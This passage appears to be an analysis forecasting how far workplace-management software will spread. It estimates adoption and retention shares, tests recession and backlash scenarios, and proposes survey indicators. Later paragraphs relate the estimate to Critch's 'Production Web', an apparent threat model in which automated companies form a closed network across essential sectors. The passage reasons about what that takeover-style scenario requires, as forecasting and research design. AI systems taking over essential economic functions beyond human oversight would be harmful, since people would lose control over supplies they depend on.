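With the middle values, the software is profitable for 55 per cent of companies. Of these, 45 per cent adopt it unprompted, and rivals push 30 per cent of the rest into adopting it, so 34 per cent of all companies adopt it. Of those adopters, 70 per cent keep it, which leaves 24 per cent of all companies using it. That final share is 4 per cent if every answer is at its lowest and 61 per cent if every answer is at its highest. These extremes are more likely than they seem, because the answers tend to be high or low together. More reliable software costs less to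 install, convinces more managers and provokes fewer complaints.

With these ranges, pressure from rivals makes the least difference, although Critch relies on it to explain why the software spreads. It affects only companies that would profit from the software but would otherwise wait to adopt it. Over twenty years it could matter much more, as companies with higher costs lose business.

A recession might raise the share of companies that act on their own from 45 to 70 per cent, which would raise the final share from 24 to 30 per cent. A backlash might cut the share that keep the software from 70 to 50 per cent, which would lower the final share to 17 per cent. If both happened, the final share would be 22 per cent, close to the original 24. A writer who reported only that figure would leave out that many companies replaced their managers in the recession and then had to bring some of them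 back.

Integration costs and slow purchasing would probably only delay adoption of the software. A law could permanently protect some managers' jobs, but it would have to cover everyday decisions. California's No Robo Bosses Act doesn't, so an employer there could still let software draw up every shift and assign every task. Customers are unlikely to prevent the change, since few of them know or care who manages a supplier's staff.

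A final share of 24 per cent would contradict the claim that the software spreads through nearly every industry, but it wouldn't rule out the Production Web. The closed network needs only enough automated companies in each essential sector, such as materials, construction and utilities. A friction confined to one of those sectors could therefore matter more than a larger one spread across the economy. If the law required people to run power companies, for instance, the network would still depend on them for its electricity.

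The best sign to watch is the share of companies that let software assign work without approval. If that share eventually approached 100 per cent, then 18 months after reaching 10 per cent it would be 50 per cent on the three-year curve, 18 per cent on the ten-year curve and 12 per cent on the thirty-year curve. A survey could easily identify the fastest curve, but it might not separate the other two, since changing one question in the Census survey moved the results by more than the six-point gap between them. Researchers could also record how often managers reject the software's recommendations, to detect whether their review is only a formality. To check the pressure from rivals, they could see whether companies that kept their managers lose more customers than similar companies that didn't.
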